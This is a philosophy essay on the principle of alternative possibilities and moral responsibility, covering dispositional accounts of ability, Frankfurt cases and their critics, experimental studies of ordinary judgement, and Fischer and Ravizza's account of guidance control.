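A wine glass is fragile, which means roughly that it is disposed to break when something hits it. If you pack the glass in bubble wrap and drop it, it doesn't break, but it is still fragile. The bubble wrap is a mask, something that stops a disposition from showing without removing it. A fink, by contrast, would remove the disposition before it could show. For example, an unwrapped glass might have a device attached that would toughen it by rearranging its molecules as soon as anything hit it. Until then the glass remains fragile, even though it wouldn't break if struck. In David Lewis's original example, which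 Cohen and Handfield (2007) recount in *Finking Frankfurt*, a sorcerer takes the place of the device.

The new dispositionalists treat abilities as dispositions, or as something very like them. For Fara, a person has the ability to do something in certain circumstances if she is disposed to do it when she tries in those circumstances. On Vihvelin's 2004 definition, a person has the ability to do something if she has inner features that, together with her choice to do it, would cause her to do it, provided she kept those features for long enough. The new dispositionalists use this approach to defend PAP against Frankfurt cases, arguing that a device that is ready to force an act only masks or finks the agent's ability to do otherwise.

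If the witness's honesty masked an ability to lie, as bubble wrap masks the fragility of the glass, then she had an alternative, and a defender of PAP could give her credit for telling the truth. The problem is that a prosecutor could use the same reasoning against the thief, by arguing that his urge to steal masked an ability to leave the scarf.

Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities might help. As Yishai Cohen explains in *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Vihvelin says that a person has the narrow ability to do something if she has what it takes, and the wide ability if she also has the means and the opportunity and "nothing external stands in her way". Cohen argues that PAP requires the wide ability. By this definition, the witness could have lied, provided that having what it takes to lie doesn't include being able to stomach it. The thief could have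 left the scarf unless his compulsion meant that he no longer had what it takes. A new dispositionalist can say that it did, but she must then explain why having what it takes to leave a scarf includes being able to resist an urge, while having what it takes to lie doesn't include having a weak conscience.

Smith's account fits the two cases better. He holds that people are free and responsible if they have the capacity to form the evaluative beliefs they should have and to bring their desires into line with those beliefs. He tests for these capacities by asking how the person would respond in a range of slightly different circumstances. The witness uses both capacities when she tells the truth. The thief already believes that he shouldn't steal, and if his urge has destroyed his capacity to act on that belief, he isn't responsible. This view is much like Wolf's and has the same consequence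 for PAP. Both capacities are for getting things right, so the witness could have them in full and still be unable to lie.

Whittle's main complaint about Fara and Vihvelin is that they have no principled way to tell what masks an ability from what removes it. She compares two people:

- Alice has a severe phobia of spiders. She would hold one if she could decide to, but she can't decide to.
- Stella steals after careful thought, with no disorder and nobody forcing her, and she has often refrained in similar situations. Determinism is true, and on this occasion a feature of her brain, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that she decides to steal.

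Fara wants to say that Alice is unable to hold a spider but, as a compatibilist, that Stella was able to refrain, so the feature of Stella's brain can only have masked her ability. But Alice's phobia and the feature of Stella's brain are both internal, and both prevent a decision. Whittle notes that duration can't distinguish the two, because a phobia that lasts only a week still makes Alice unable to hold a spider during that week. She concludes that the new dispositionalists need an account of the ability to decide and haven't given one.

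The witness falls between Alice and Stella. She is like Stella in that she has no disorder, has lied on other occasions, and thinks before she answers. She is like Alice in that a lasting trait, which she and her friends can name, rules out a decision to lie. Most people would be more willing to say "she couldn't" of the witness than of Stella. If a theory holds that Alice's fear removes an ability while the witness's honesty only masks one, it has to explain the difference by something other than how firmly each trait settles what the person does.

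### When the mask is the agent's own character

Cohen and Handfield argue that bubble wrap differs decisively from honesty because the wrap is outside the glass, while honesty is part of the witness. They consider a glass whose own material would turn very tough the moment anything hit it. One could call this glass fragile and the toughening a fink, but it seems more natural to say that the glass isn't fragile.

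Cohen and Handfield support this with a test from Sungho Choi, which is whether an exact duplicate of the object, under the same laws of nature, would obviously have the disposition. A duplicate of the packed glass, standing unwrapped on a shelf, is obviously fragile. A duplicate of the self-toughening glass also toughens, and if one did break, it would be because of outside interference. Cohen and Handfield therefore conjecture that nothing intrinsic to an object can mask or fink its dispositions. If a fragile glass acquired an intrinsic feature that kept it from breaking, it would stop being fragile.

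Cohen and Handfield apply the conjecture to Frankfurt's willing addict. Her body includes the addiction, and an exact duplicate of her body would be addicted too. So the addiction doesn't mask a disposition to abstain, because she no longer has one. If abilities are dispositions, she can't abstain, yet Cohen and Handfield think that she is responsible for taking the drug. Smith could reply that the addiction isn't really part of her, and that she keeps the ability to abstain. But then the unwilling addict keeps it too, and it becomes hard to explain why he isn't to blame. (They consider the suggestion that he has the ability but is unable to exercise it, and answer that the willing addict would then deserve the same excuse.)

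As the earlier discussion of the willing addict showed, a defender of PAP may just deny that she is responsible. The argument is more troubling when it concerns the witness:

1. If something intrinsic to a person would always stop her from doing a certain thing, she has no disposition to do it.
2. The witness's honesty is intrinsic to her and would always stop her from lying to a court.
3. So she has no disposition to lie to a court.
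4. If abilities are dispositions, she is therefore unable to lie to a court.
5. But she is responsible for telling the truth.
6. So if abilities are dispositions, responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise.

The argument depends on the conjecture behind its first premise. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, develops the idea further and suggests that immunity to intrinsic finks could help distinguish dispositions from other properties. Hsiao, by contrast, defends Smith, arguing that the objection is inconclusive because it relies on a debatable presupposition. Randolph Clarke also disagreed with Choi in *Intrinsic Finks* (2008), arguing that nobody had given a good reason to rule out such finks.

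If Clarke is right, the witness might keep the disposition to lie to a court, even though her honesty would destroy it as soon as she began to lie. It isn't obvious that this would give her an alternative in any sense that matters to praise. Clarke himself used similar cases against Vihvelin. In these cases, as Wallace reports them, a person would lose the inner basis of an ability by trying to exercise it. Vihvelin's definition depends on what would happen if the person tried and kept that basis, so someone can satisfy it although every real attempt would fail. Accepting intrinsic finks may therefore allow that a person keeps the disposition, but still leave it doubtful that she is able to act on it.

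A new dispositionalist could also point to the witness's record at poker. Whittle discusses fragile glasses with a strong spot. Such a glass reliably bounces if it falls in one particular way, but it is still fragile because it breaks in most other falls. The witness's honesty under oath might be a strong spot in someone otherwise able to lie. That seems a fair description of her, but it preserves only her general ability to lie, and Ben's general ability to swim had no bearing on whether he was to blame.

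### List's agential possibility

When Christian List asks what is possible for an agent, he holds fixed the higher-level facts, including people's beliefs and the objects around them, and leaves open the lower-level facts about neurons and atoms. One psychological state can correspond to many arrangements of atoms, which may develop in different ways. An agent can therefore have several possible next acts at the level of psychology even if physics allows only one. List calls this agential possibility and thinks free will requires alternatives of this kind.

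His argument appeals to the sciences of behaviour. Decision theorists begin with a set of options, and adding or removing an option, even one the agent wouldn't choose, can change what they predict the agent will do. If each agent only ever had one option, it would be trivially true that people choose the option with the highest expected utility, and also that they choose the one with the lowest.

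Agential possibility answers the worry that physics leaves an agent no alternatives better than the worry that character does. The witness's honesty is a psychological fact, so List holds it fixed. If her honesty, her beliefs and the scene in court together leave her only one thing to do, she had no agential alternative, regardless of what was physically possible. List can reply that psychological facts often make one option rational without ruling out the others. He might then say that the honest witness ranks lying last but can still do it, whereas the thief's compulsion makes walking away impossible. That would give the verdicts most people want, but it amounts to denying that the witness's honesty settles what she does, which was the feature that made her case interesting.

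Knowles agrees that prediction requires options, but he sees no reason why these should depend on all the higher-level facts and no lower-level ones. For example, a man may be able to bend one shiny piece of metal with his teeth but not another because only the first is gold, which is a fact about its microscopic structure. In Knowles's other example, someone predicting which ice cream Freddy will buy from a van starts with the flavours on sale, then uses Freddy's tastes to work out which he will choose. Freddy's tastes are higher-level facts, but they help to predict his choice among the options and don't determine what the options are.

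### Knowles on internal traits

Knowles builds his own view on the example of Freddy. To find out what a person could have done, he holds fixed everything about the situation outside her will and leaves open her character, values, desires and intentions. Her physique and her speed at mathematics count as outside the will, so wanting to run a hundred metres in under ten seconds is not enough to make her able to do it. An act was open to her if it was possible given everything held fixed.

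Knowles's view differs from the conditional analysis. Suppose a hypnotist has made a man not want to go for a walk. He would go if he wanted to, so on the conditional analysis he is free to go, but in fact he isn't. Knowles can agree that he isn't free, because the hypnosis is an external fact that rules the walk out.

Incompatibilists will object that leaving facts out is illegitimate, because what a person could *really* have done depends on the whole past and all the laws of nature. Knowles replies that this too is possibility relative to certain facts, and that holding more facts fixed doesn't make it more real. If we held every fact fixed, the only possible act would be the actual one. He accepts that anyone who leaves facts out needs a better reason than convenience or ignorance.

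He argues from how excuses work. A bank clerk who hands money to an armed robber can say that anyone would have done the same. If this is true, even a saint would have handed over the money, so the act shows nothing bad about the clerk in particular. If the callous man gave the same excuse but counted his own traits among the circumstances, he would be saying "Anyone exactly like me would have done the same." Knowles remarks that this reads "more like a mea culpa than an excuse". A lack of alternatives excuses people when they would have lacked them whatever they were like, but not when their own traits removed the alternatives.

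By this standard the callous man could have helped and the witness could have lied, since a less honest person in her seat might well have done so. She therefore still deserves credit even if PAP is true. Knowles places the thief's urge outside the gap, although this case is harder because the urge is a desire and so seems to belong inside. He argues that such a compulsion is an affliction that interferes with the person's normal way of making decisions and reflects nothing about who he is, so the thief's plea resembles the clerk's. Knowles doesn't extend this to every disorder, and he wouldn't excuse a kleptomaniac who defended his stealing with "That's just the way I am".

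So the view gives appealing verdicts on both the witness and the thief, but the verdict on the thief depends on a distinction between desires that belong to a person's true self and desires that don't. Knowles admits that he has no better account of this distinction than Frankfurt's. He points out that everybody needs some such distinction, if only to deal with hypnosis and brainwashing. He is right, but hypnosis and brainwashing have an obvious outside source, while the thief's urge may have developed as he grew up.

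The argument about excuses is convincing about what an act reveals about a person, but it is less clear that it covers everything in blame. Knowles thinks it contradictory to say that someone's act shows him to be wicked but that we can't blame him. Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability makes this consistent, since an act can be attributable to someone whom it would be unfair to punish. "Anyone exactly like me would have done the same" is no defence against the charge of callousness, but a man who had no say in becoming callous might offer it against a punishment, and Knowles has not shown that it would be worthless there.

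### Wallace's dilemma

Whereas Knowles asks which acts were possible, the new dispositionalists want to explain what an ability is. Wallace (not the R. Jay Wallace who criticised Smart) argues that explaining free agents' abilities entirely in terms of dispositions leaves out something essential. He starts from van Inwagen's observation that a man who understands French will understand it when he hears it, whether he likes it or not. But if a man can speak French, it doesn't follow that there are any circumstances in which he would speak it whether he liked it or not. Unlike a glass, which doesn't settle whether it breaks, people settle for themselves whether they speak, and Wallace thinks an account of free will should explain how.

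The natural answer is that human dispositions involve activity, such as choosing and trying, whereas the glass only reacts. Wallace asks where in the disposition this activity is supposed to occur. His dilemma applies to the witness as follows.

Suppose the disposition produces an agent's choice. She is disposed to choose according to the reasons she recognises, which is how Wallace reads Fischer and Ravizza's view. She doesn't settle which reasons she recognises, and if her choice simply follows from them, she doesn't seem to settle her choice either. If one answers that she exercises an ability to choose, the account explains one ability by another. Compatibilists then lose their reason for turning to dispositions, since nobody has shown that this further ability is compatible with determinism.

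Suppose instead that the activity triggers the disposition, so that she is disposed, as Vihvelin holds, to choose for reasons when she *tries* to. If she doesn't settle whether she tries, the activity was never under her control. If she does, she has an ability to try, which the account leaves unexplained. This is Lehrer's problem about the red candy again, and Wallace thinks his dilemma shows why it keeps coming back.

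The same problem arises for chancy dispositions, so determinism isn't its source. A radioactive atom may or may not decay in the next minute, but the atom doesn't settle which happens. Wallace presents the dilemma as a serious drawback of these theories, not a refutation. He thinks compatibilists can respond in two ways. They can stop explaining freedom by abilities, as Carolina Sartorio does when she appeals to the actual causes of an act, or they can keep explaining it by abilities without reducing those abilities to anything else, as he takes Wolf and Nelkin to do.

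Wallace remarks in passing that a person doesn't settle that she tries when an overwhelming desire she doesn't endorse causes her to try. That closely describes the thief but not the witness, who endorses her honesty and answers only after thinking about what to say. She may therefore settle what she tells the court even if she couldn't have said anything else. But Wallace treats settling as a basic notion, so his argument offers little to persuade someone who doubts that she settles her answer when her honesty has already settled it.

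## Frankfurt cases: acts made inevitable by something that does not cause them

If the witness really couldn't have lied, anyone who wants to give her credit for that answer can give up the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP). The best-known reason for giving it up comes from Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Frankfurt suspected that PAP seems obvious because of the examples people use. When they imagine someone who couldn't have done otherwise, they think of coercion, hypnosis or an inner compulsion, where the same circumstances make the person act and rule out anything else. He looked for cases in which something rules out the alternatives without making the person act.

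### From threats to Black

In Frankfurt's example, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does it. Frankfurt thought that Jones's responsibility depends on what actually moved him. If Jones is so stubborn that he ignores the threat, he is as responsible as he would have been without it, but the threat didn't take away his alternatives. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he isn't responsible for the act, though he may be responsible for having decided on it earlier. If he is more reasonable, he takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but his earlier decision is what moves him. In that case he seems fully responsible even though he also seems to have had no alternative.

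A defender of PAP can reply that the reasonable Jones did have an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt didn't try to settle this. Instead he changed the example:

- Black wants Jones to perform a certain act, but would prefer not to show his hand.
- He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He is an excellent judge of such things, and he will step in only if he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else.
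- If he steps in, he will make sure that Jones both decides on the act and performs it.
- Jones decides on the act for his own reasons and performs it, so Black does nothing.

Frankfurt let readers choose any method for Black that they think would remove Jones's alternatives, such as a potion, hypnosis or direct control of his nerves. They can also replace Black with a machine, or with natural forces that have no purpose. To explain how Black knows what Jones will decide, Frankfurt supposed that Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to decide on one of two acts, and never before he decided on the other.

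Frankfurt concluded that Jones deserves the same praise or blame he would have deserved if Black had been absent. Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons without Black, so Black's presence gives us no reason to judge him differently.

In 1983 Frankfurt gave a less fantastic example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A man takes a drug because he expects to enjoy it. He doesn't know that he is addicted to it, and that if he hadn't decided on his own to take it, the addiction would have driven him to. Because he does decide on his own, the addiction stays dormant and, unlike the willing addict's craving, has no influence on him. The addiction is part of him, so something inside a person can rule out every alternative and still play no part in what he does.

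Fischer (2012) traces such cases back to John Locke. In Locke's example, someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person the man longs to see, then locks the door. The man wakes and gladly stays, unaware that he can't leave. Locke's example is weaker than Frankfurt's because the man could have decided to leave and tried the door. A defender of PAP can therefore say that he is responsible only for deciding to stay. The defender can't say the same about Jones, because Black would have controlled Jones's decision as well as his movements.

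Some defenders of PAP limit the principle to ordinary circumstances, on the grounds that nobody like Black exists. But Fischer and Ravizza describe an ordinary driving lesson in which Sally steers right, and her instructor, who has a second set of controls, would have turned the car right if she hadn't. Even a strange case, if coherent, would show that responsibility can exist without alternatives, however often the two go together.

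### The argument against PAP

Cova (2014), in *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual*, sets out the usual argument, which compares Jones's situation with a normal one:

1. In a normal case, without Black, Jones is morally responsible for what he does.
2. The only difference in the Frankfurt case is the presence of Black, who does nothing, and this makes no difference to Jones's responsibility.
3. So Jones is morally responsible in the Frankfurt case.
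4. In the Frankfurt case, Jones could not have done otherwise.
5. So PAP is false.

Neil Levy questioned the second step. He imagined Jillian, a good swimmer with a phobia of deep water, who sees a child drowning. She thinks she could save the child, but without help she would panic. She doesn't know that a neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain that would calm her if she decided to try. If she walks on, she seems responsible for the child's death, whereas without the chip she would be to blame only for not trying. So a device that does nothing can apparently give someone an ability that matters to responsibility, and Levy asked why such a device couldn't also take one away.

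Cova replies that the chip changes what Jillian has failed to do, because it makes a rescue possible, whereas Black doesn't change what Jones has done. Cova also points out that opponents of PAP don't need the comparison with a normal case. They can begin at the third step if the story alone makes it clear that Jones is responsible.

### The dilemma about the warning sign

Black needs a way to tell what Jones is about to decide. David Widerker, Robert Kane and Carl Ginet each argued that this creates a dilemma.

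Suppose the twitch, or whatever causes it, determines Jones's decision. Libertarians, the incompatibilists who believe that people have free will, will then deny that Jones is clearly responsible, because something settled his decision before he made it. Insisting that he is responsible anyway would assume what is in dispute.

Now suppose that the twitch doesn't determine the decision. Jones twitches in the way Black hoped, so Black doesn't intervene. But Jones can still decide the other way, so he has a real alternative. Neither supposition gives us someone who is clearly responsible and also unable to do otherwise.

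The dilemma is difficult to avoid because, as *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* explains, the story begins by inviting readers to imagine a Jones whom they would hold responsible. A libertarian may therefore specify that Jones can choose otherwise given the actual past and the laws of nature, and no twitch can guarantee what that Jones will do. Frankfurt noted that an early phase of deciding might cause the later phases even if nothing earlier determined that early phase. But any freedom would then occur at the time of the twitch, and libertarians usually want it at the time of the decision.

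Loutensock, in *Ginet's Argument Against Frankfurt Cases*, argues that Ginet begs the question by making Jones's responsibility depend on whether he could have prevented the sign, which already assumes that responsibility requires alternatives. The charge has some merit, but Frankfurt's side has to produce an example that its opponents should accept, and a libertarian may reasonably reject one in which something other than Jones has settled his decision.

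Fischer accepts the version in which the sign determines the decision, but he leaves open whether Jones is responsible. He argues that if Jones isn't responsible, Black can't be the reason, because Black had no effect on him. The reason must be how the decision came about, so lacking alternatives doesn't by itself excuse anyone.

The reply relies on the idea that something with no effect on an act can't matter to responsibility for it. That idea is doubtful when stated so broadly. The thief who took the scarf fought his urge as hard as he could. His effort had no effect on what he did, but it is a good reason not to blame him. Fischer could answer that the thief's effort, unlike Black's presence, reveals something about the agent. That seems right, but it narrows the idea, and a defender of PAP will say that the lack of an alternative is another exception.

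Mele and Robb (1998) remove the sign in *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases*. In a version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will make Jones decide to vote Republican at a certain moment unless he makes that decision on his own at that moment. The process doesn't monitor or disturb Jones's deliberation, which can be as undetermined as libertarians require. When the moment comes, Jones decides on his own to vote Republican.

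For Mele and Robb's case to work, the process must also have blocked whatever would have happened in Jones's brain if he had decided differently. Critics object that a brain in which only one decision remains possible looks very much like a brain that determines the decision. Mele and Robb can reply that Jones never came up against the blocks and that they didn't influence his thinking. Whether that reply is enough depends on whether libertarians object to the lack of alternatives itself or only to something forcing Jones's decision.

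Derk Pereboom kept the device but changed what it detects. In his example, Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. He will refrain only if a strong moral reason occurs to him, and even then he might go ahead. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur. A neuroscientist has fitted Joe with a device that would make him choose to evade the tax if it detected such a reason. No such reason occurs to him, so the device does nothing, and he chooses to evade the tax.

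No prior sign determines Joe's choice, since the moral reason could have occurred to him at any moment. Yet the device would have stopped him before he could choose to pay. Pereboom's case therefore avoids the original dilemma, but its force depends partly on why no moral reason occurred to Joe. If he could have considered whether evasion was wrong, he had an alternative that looks relevant to blame, but if the reason could only have come to him by luck, he had less control than the story first suggests.

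### Flickers of freedom

Even if Black's control is perfect, Jones could have failed to decide *on his own*, in which case Black would have made him decide. Fischer called such small alternatives "flickers of freedom." Margery Naylor used this one to defend PAP, arguing that Jones is responsible for acting on his own, which he could have avoided.

Fischer replied that this alternative isn't robust, meaning it is too slight to explain why Jones is responsible. If Black had stepped in, he would have controlled what Jones did. It is hard to see how the possibility of something merely happening to Jones could make him responsible for what he does.

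Some defenders of PAP answer that the flicker needn't be something Jones does, because it matters only as a sign that nothing determined his decision. Others say that if Black had stepped in, Jones would have refrained from making the decision himself, and that refraining is enough of an alternative. Michael Robinson argues along these lines that an omission can be a robust alternative even when the agent doesn't intend it. On this view, if Jones does wrong, he could have avoided blame by not deciding on the wrong act himself, and Black would then have been to blame for whatever followed.

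Robinson's version identifies an alternative in which Jones would have been blameless. But Jones knows nothing about Black, so he couldn't have aimed at that outcome as such. Michael McKenna suggests that an alternative matters only if it was in the agent's control, was morally less bad, and was something they could reasonably have considered. Jones could reasonably have considered not doing wrong, but it is much less clear that he controlled an outcome in which Black took over before Jones had decided anything.

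Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, makes a more basic objection. A Frankfurt case needs a mechanism that could cause Jones to perform an action he can't avoid performing, and she argues that this is inconsistent with what it is to act. If so, Black could move Jones's body but couldn't make him act. The objection also implies that if the witness's honesty caused her to tell the truth and she couldn't have avoided it, then telling the truth wasn't an action of hers, which is hard to believe of someone who considered the question and answered it.

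Flickers don't help a defender of PAP with the witness either. Nobody was waiting to take over, so she could only have told the truth on her own. She might have hesitated or used different words, but neither possibility explains why she deserves credit for not lying. Her case also doesn't need a warning sign. Her honesty determines her answer, so a libertarian can object to the case directly, as in the version of the dilemma where the twitch determines Jones's decision.

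### When the block also produces the act

Jones's act was made inevitable by something that did not cause it, as with Max's idle device in "Villain". The witness's honesty did cause her answer, so the verdict on Jones doesn't settle whether she is responsible for it.

Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, limits Frankfurt's result in a similar way. An incompatibilist can agree that responsibility doesn't require control over alternatives and still hold that determinism rules out responsibility. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature actually lead to the decision, unlike Black, who only waits in the background.

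The witness was unable to lie because her honesty was so firm. If it had been slightly weaker, so that she was just able to lie, she would probably still have thought about the oath and told the truth for the same reasons. The extra firmness therefore made little difference to what she did. The thief, however, was already trying as hard as he could to resist his urge. If it had been slightly weaker, so that he was just able to resist it, he would probably have left without the scarf. His inability to resist therefore made the difference between stealing and not stealing. The callous man is like the witness, because if he had been slightly less callous and just able to help, he would probably still have walked past.

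This comparison supports treating the thief differently from the other two, but it is only an analogy with Black. Removing Black doesn't change the actual causes of Jones's act, whereas weakening the witness's honesty changes one of the causes of her answer. An incompatibilist will say that the honesty she actually had settled her answer, and that imagining a weaker honesty that wouldn't have settled it doesn't help.

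Frankfurt proposed a replacement for PAP to deal with such cases. He first considered the principle that a person isn't responsible for an act if he did it *because* he could not have done otherwise. He rejected this because it would still let incompatibilists argue from determinism to the conclusion that nobody is responsible. His own principle is that a person isn't responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Frankfurt thought that when someone pleads "I had to do it", we also take him to mean that he didn't do it because he really wanted to.

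Frankfurt's principle doesn't excuse the witness or the callous man. Something made each act unavoidable and helped to produce it, but she told the truth because she wanted to be honest, and he walked past because he didn't care. The principle does excuse the thief, who stole only because he couldn't resist.

Someone who wanted to do something still has the excuse if that desire didn't move him to do it. The Jones who panicked had wanted to perform the act and had decided to, but when the time came only fear moved him. Likewise, a thief who would like a scarf still has the excuse if his compulsion alone makes him take it.

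The principle depends on what a person "really" wants, so applying it involves the difficult question of which desires are a person's own. It also covers only when someone is excused and doesn't imply that everyone else is to blame. Frankfurt wrote only that a person who acts unavoidably, but because he really wants to, "may well be" responsible. The principle is therefore compatible with Wolf's view that JoJo, the dictator's son, isn't to blame.

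The callous man raises a further problem because his wrong was an omission. In an example from van Inwagen, Bob sees someone robbing and beating a man and decides not to bother calling the police. Unknown to Bob, every phone in the city is dead. He is to blame for not trying to call, but apparently not for failing to call. So an obstacle sometimes excuses a person even when it had no effect on his decision.

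The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Luke, a lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown because he is lazy and indifferent. If he had considered a rescue, a hidden fear would have paralysed him and kept him from even choosing to try. Luke still seems blameworthy, because the fear stayed dormant and his indifference explains why he did nothing. If we remove the hidden fear and suppose that his indifference is itself too deep for him to consider a rescue, he becomes the callous man. His reasons are the same as before, and it would be odd if he escaped blame because he cared even less. Wolf would still answer that a dormant fear leaves the ability to respond to reasons intact, while indifference this deep may not.

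### Experiments on ordinary judgement

Philosophers on both sides often claim that ordinary people agree with them, and several experiments have tested this. In *Frankfurt and the folk*, Miller and Feltz (2011) ran two studies using agents who lacked the alternatives that moral responsibility requires under two popular principles. Participants still judged these agents morally responsible, blameworthy and at fault.

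In one of their stories, Mr Green wants Mr Jones, a security guard, to steal Mrs Green's car at midnight. Neuroscientists have secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will send impulses at exactly midnight to make him decide to steal it. At that same moment Jones decides on his own to steal the car, so the impulses have no effect. The story resembles Mele and Robb's because the device isn't triggered by a sign of what Jones will decide.

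Cova gave the same story to 200 people in the United States, recruited online. He analysed the answers of the 179 who agreed that Jones could neither have avoided stealing the car nor have done anything else at that moment. Of these, 163 (91%) said Jones was morally responsible. Cova also asked them whether they had compared the story with one in which Mr Green was absent. Of the 82 who had, 6% denied Jones was responsible, as did 11% of those who hadn't, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This supports Cova's claim that people can judge the case directly.

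Participants most often explained their answer by saying that Jones had made a decision, had acted on his own, or had not been made to act by an outside force. These reasons are close to Frankfurt's own. But they apply to Jones because the device was idle, so we can't infer from this result what the same people would say if whatever made the act unavoidable also caused it.

Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, tested constraints that actually operated on the agent. In their stories, Bill discovers that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers later seize their plane and order Bill to shoot Frank, which he does. In some versions, Bill had already decided to kill Frank and shoots him without reluctance. In others, he had decided not to stand in the way of his wife and Frank, and the order horrifies him.

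The first experiment had 72 participants and compared two levels of pressure. The second had 48 and added a "compliance drug" that makes Bill unable to disobey. All were students in philosophy classes at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They rated their agreement that Bill was responsible for Frank's death on a seven-point scale, with these average results:

| Pressure on Bill | Bill wants to kill Frank | Bill doesn't want to |
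|---|---|---|
| Moderate: he might be able to resist | 5.49 | 4.38 |
| High: armed hijackers leave him no way to resist | 4.81 | 3.11 |
| Compliance drug | 3.25 | 2.25 |

The first two rows combine data from both experiments. In a third experiment, 48 Princeton students rated how free Bill was to do otherwise. The average was 6.63 when nobody was forcing him and 1.98 when he had taken the drug, so the students did understand that the drug left him almost no alternative.

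Participants held Bill more responsible when he wanted to kill Frank, even under the drug. But the drug lowered their ratings a lot, and the willing Bill's average of 3.25 is below the middle of the scale. The second experiment had only about eight people for each version of the story, so the averages are rough.

The drugged Bill is almost the reverse of the dormant addict. His desire to kill Frank plays no part in the shooting, and the drug moves his hand while he watches, feeling like a puppet. Frankfurt's revised principle would excuse him for the shooting, which fits the low ratings but not the extra responsibility that participants assigned to the willing Bill. Woolfolk and colleagues suggest that participants may have been responding to the desire itself, which Bill did control. In the cases of the witness and the callous man, the motive that moves the person also rules out the alternative.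 Neither the car story nor the hijacking stories include such a motive.

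## Guidance control and responsiveness to reasons

The witness's honesty both moved her to tell the truth and kept her from lying, so any credit for her answer has to depend on how she came to give it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have developed the most detailed theory that bases responsibility on how an act comes about. They accept the traditional view that responsible people control what they do, but they deny that this control requires the power to do otherwise.

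### Two kinds of control

In an example from Fischer and Ravizza, Sally is taking a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. She turns the wheel because she wants to go right, and the car goes where she steers it, so she has guidance control of the car. She lacks regulative control, which includes the power to do otherwise, because the instructor would have stopped her from taking the car anywhere else. Drivers usually have both kinds of control, which makes the difference easy to miss.

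Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, draws the same distinction with a faulty car. A driver signals, turns the wheel and goes right. He doesn't know that the steering is broken and that the car would have veered right exactly as it did if he had tried to steer in any other direction. Since he never tries, the fault makes no difference. Fischer contrasts this with a case in which a driver's sneeze or seizure sends the car to the right, so that he causes the turn but doesn't guide it.

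Like the man in Locke's locked room, this driver could still have decided and tried to do something else, so Fischer relies on Frankfurt cases to remove those alternatives too. Someone who finds Frankfurt cases unconvincing can therefore accept the distinction between guidance and regulative control and still think responsibility requires both.

Fischer's position, semicompatibilism, is that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility, whether or not it is compatible with the power to do otherwise. Part of the appeal for him is that our moral responsibility wouldn't depend on whether physicists found that the probabilities in the laws of nature were 99% or 100%. He grants that this is only a reason to want such a theory and doesn't show that it is true.

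### What guidance control requires

A person has guidance control of an act if and only if the act comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Todd and Tognazzini (2008) point out in *A Problem for Guidance Control* that this combines two conditions: the mechanism must respond to reasons to the right degree, and it must be the agent's own. The second condition, ownership, is needed because someone could secretly stimulate a person's brain and produce a process that meets the first condition but is not her own. According to Fischer and Ravizza, an agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. A responsible agent must also know enough about what she is doing, but that requirement is separate from control.

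Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way an act comes about, which is the kind of process that actually leads to it, such as ordinary deliberation. It can be difficult to tell one kind of process from another.

Whether a process responds to reasons depends on what would happen in other situations. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* gives a rough general definition, on which a person does something in a reasons-responsive way if she would refrain in a range of possible situations where she has sufficient reason to. A sufficient reason is one strong enough to settle what she should do. This condition may seem equivalent to the ability to do otherwise.

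The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) illustrates Fischer's account with a Frankfurt case about three musicians. Frank Zappa plays the banjo because he feels like it. Normally, he would have played the guitar instead if Jimi Hendrix had asked him to. But Jerry Garcia wants to hear the banjo and would have manipulated Frank into playing it at any sign of reluctance. With Jerry there, Frank would have kept playing the banjo even if Jimi had asked for the guitar, so Frank himself doesn't seem responsive to such a request. However, the deliberation that actually led him to play the banjo would have led him to pick up the guitar if Jimi had asked and Jerry hadn't interfered. Fischer and Ravizza therefore test the mechanism rather than the agent, by keeping the mechanism the same, changing the reasons, and leaving out Jerry's intervention.

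The new dispositionalists, who treat abilities as dispositions, would use much the same test to conclude that Frank was able to put down the banjo. Fischer concludes only that Frank's actual playing was of a kind that responds to reasons. When we say that a glass would break if someone hit it, we are describing the glass as it is now, and Fischer likewise uses other possible situations to describe the process that actually took place. Carolina Sartorio thinks that such theories don't need mechanisms. On her view, Jimi's not asking was one of the causes of Frank's playing, so the actual causes already include Frank's sensitivity to reasons.

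### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to choose and act on those reasons.

To define the three grades of responsiveness, let *S* be the set of all possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the person has sufficient reason to do something other than what she actually did. Let *R* be the situations in *S* in which she recognises that reason, and let *A* be the situations in *R* in which she also chooses to act on it and does so.

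- The mechanism is **strongly** responsive if she recognises the reason and acts on it in every situation in *S*, so that *A* = *S*.
- It is **weakly** responsive if she does so in at least one situation, so that *A* is not empty.
- It is **moderately** responsive if *R* forms an understandable pattern and includes some moral reasons, and *A* is not empty.

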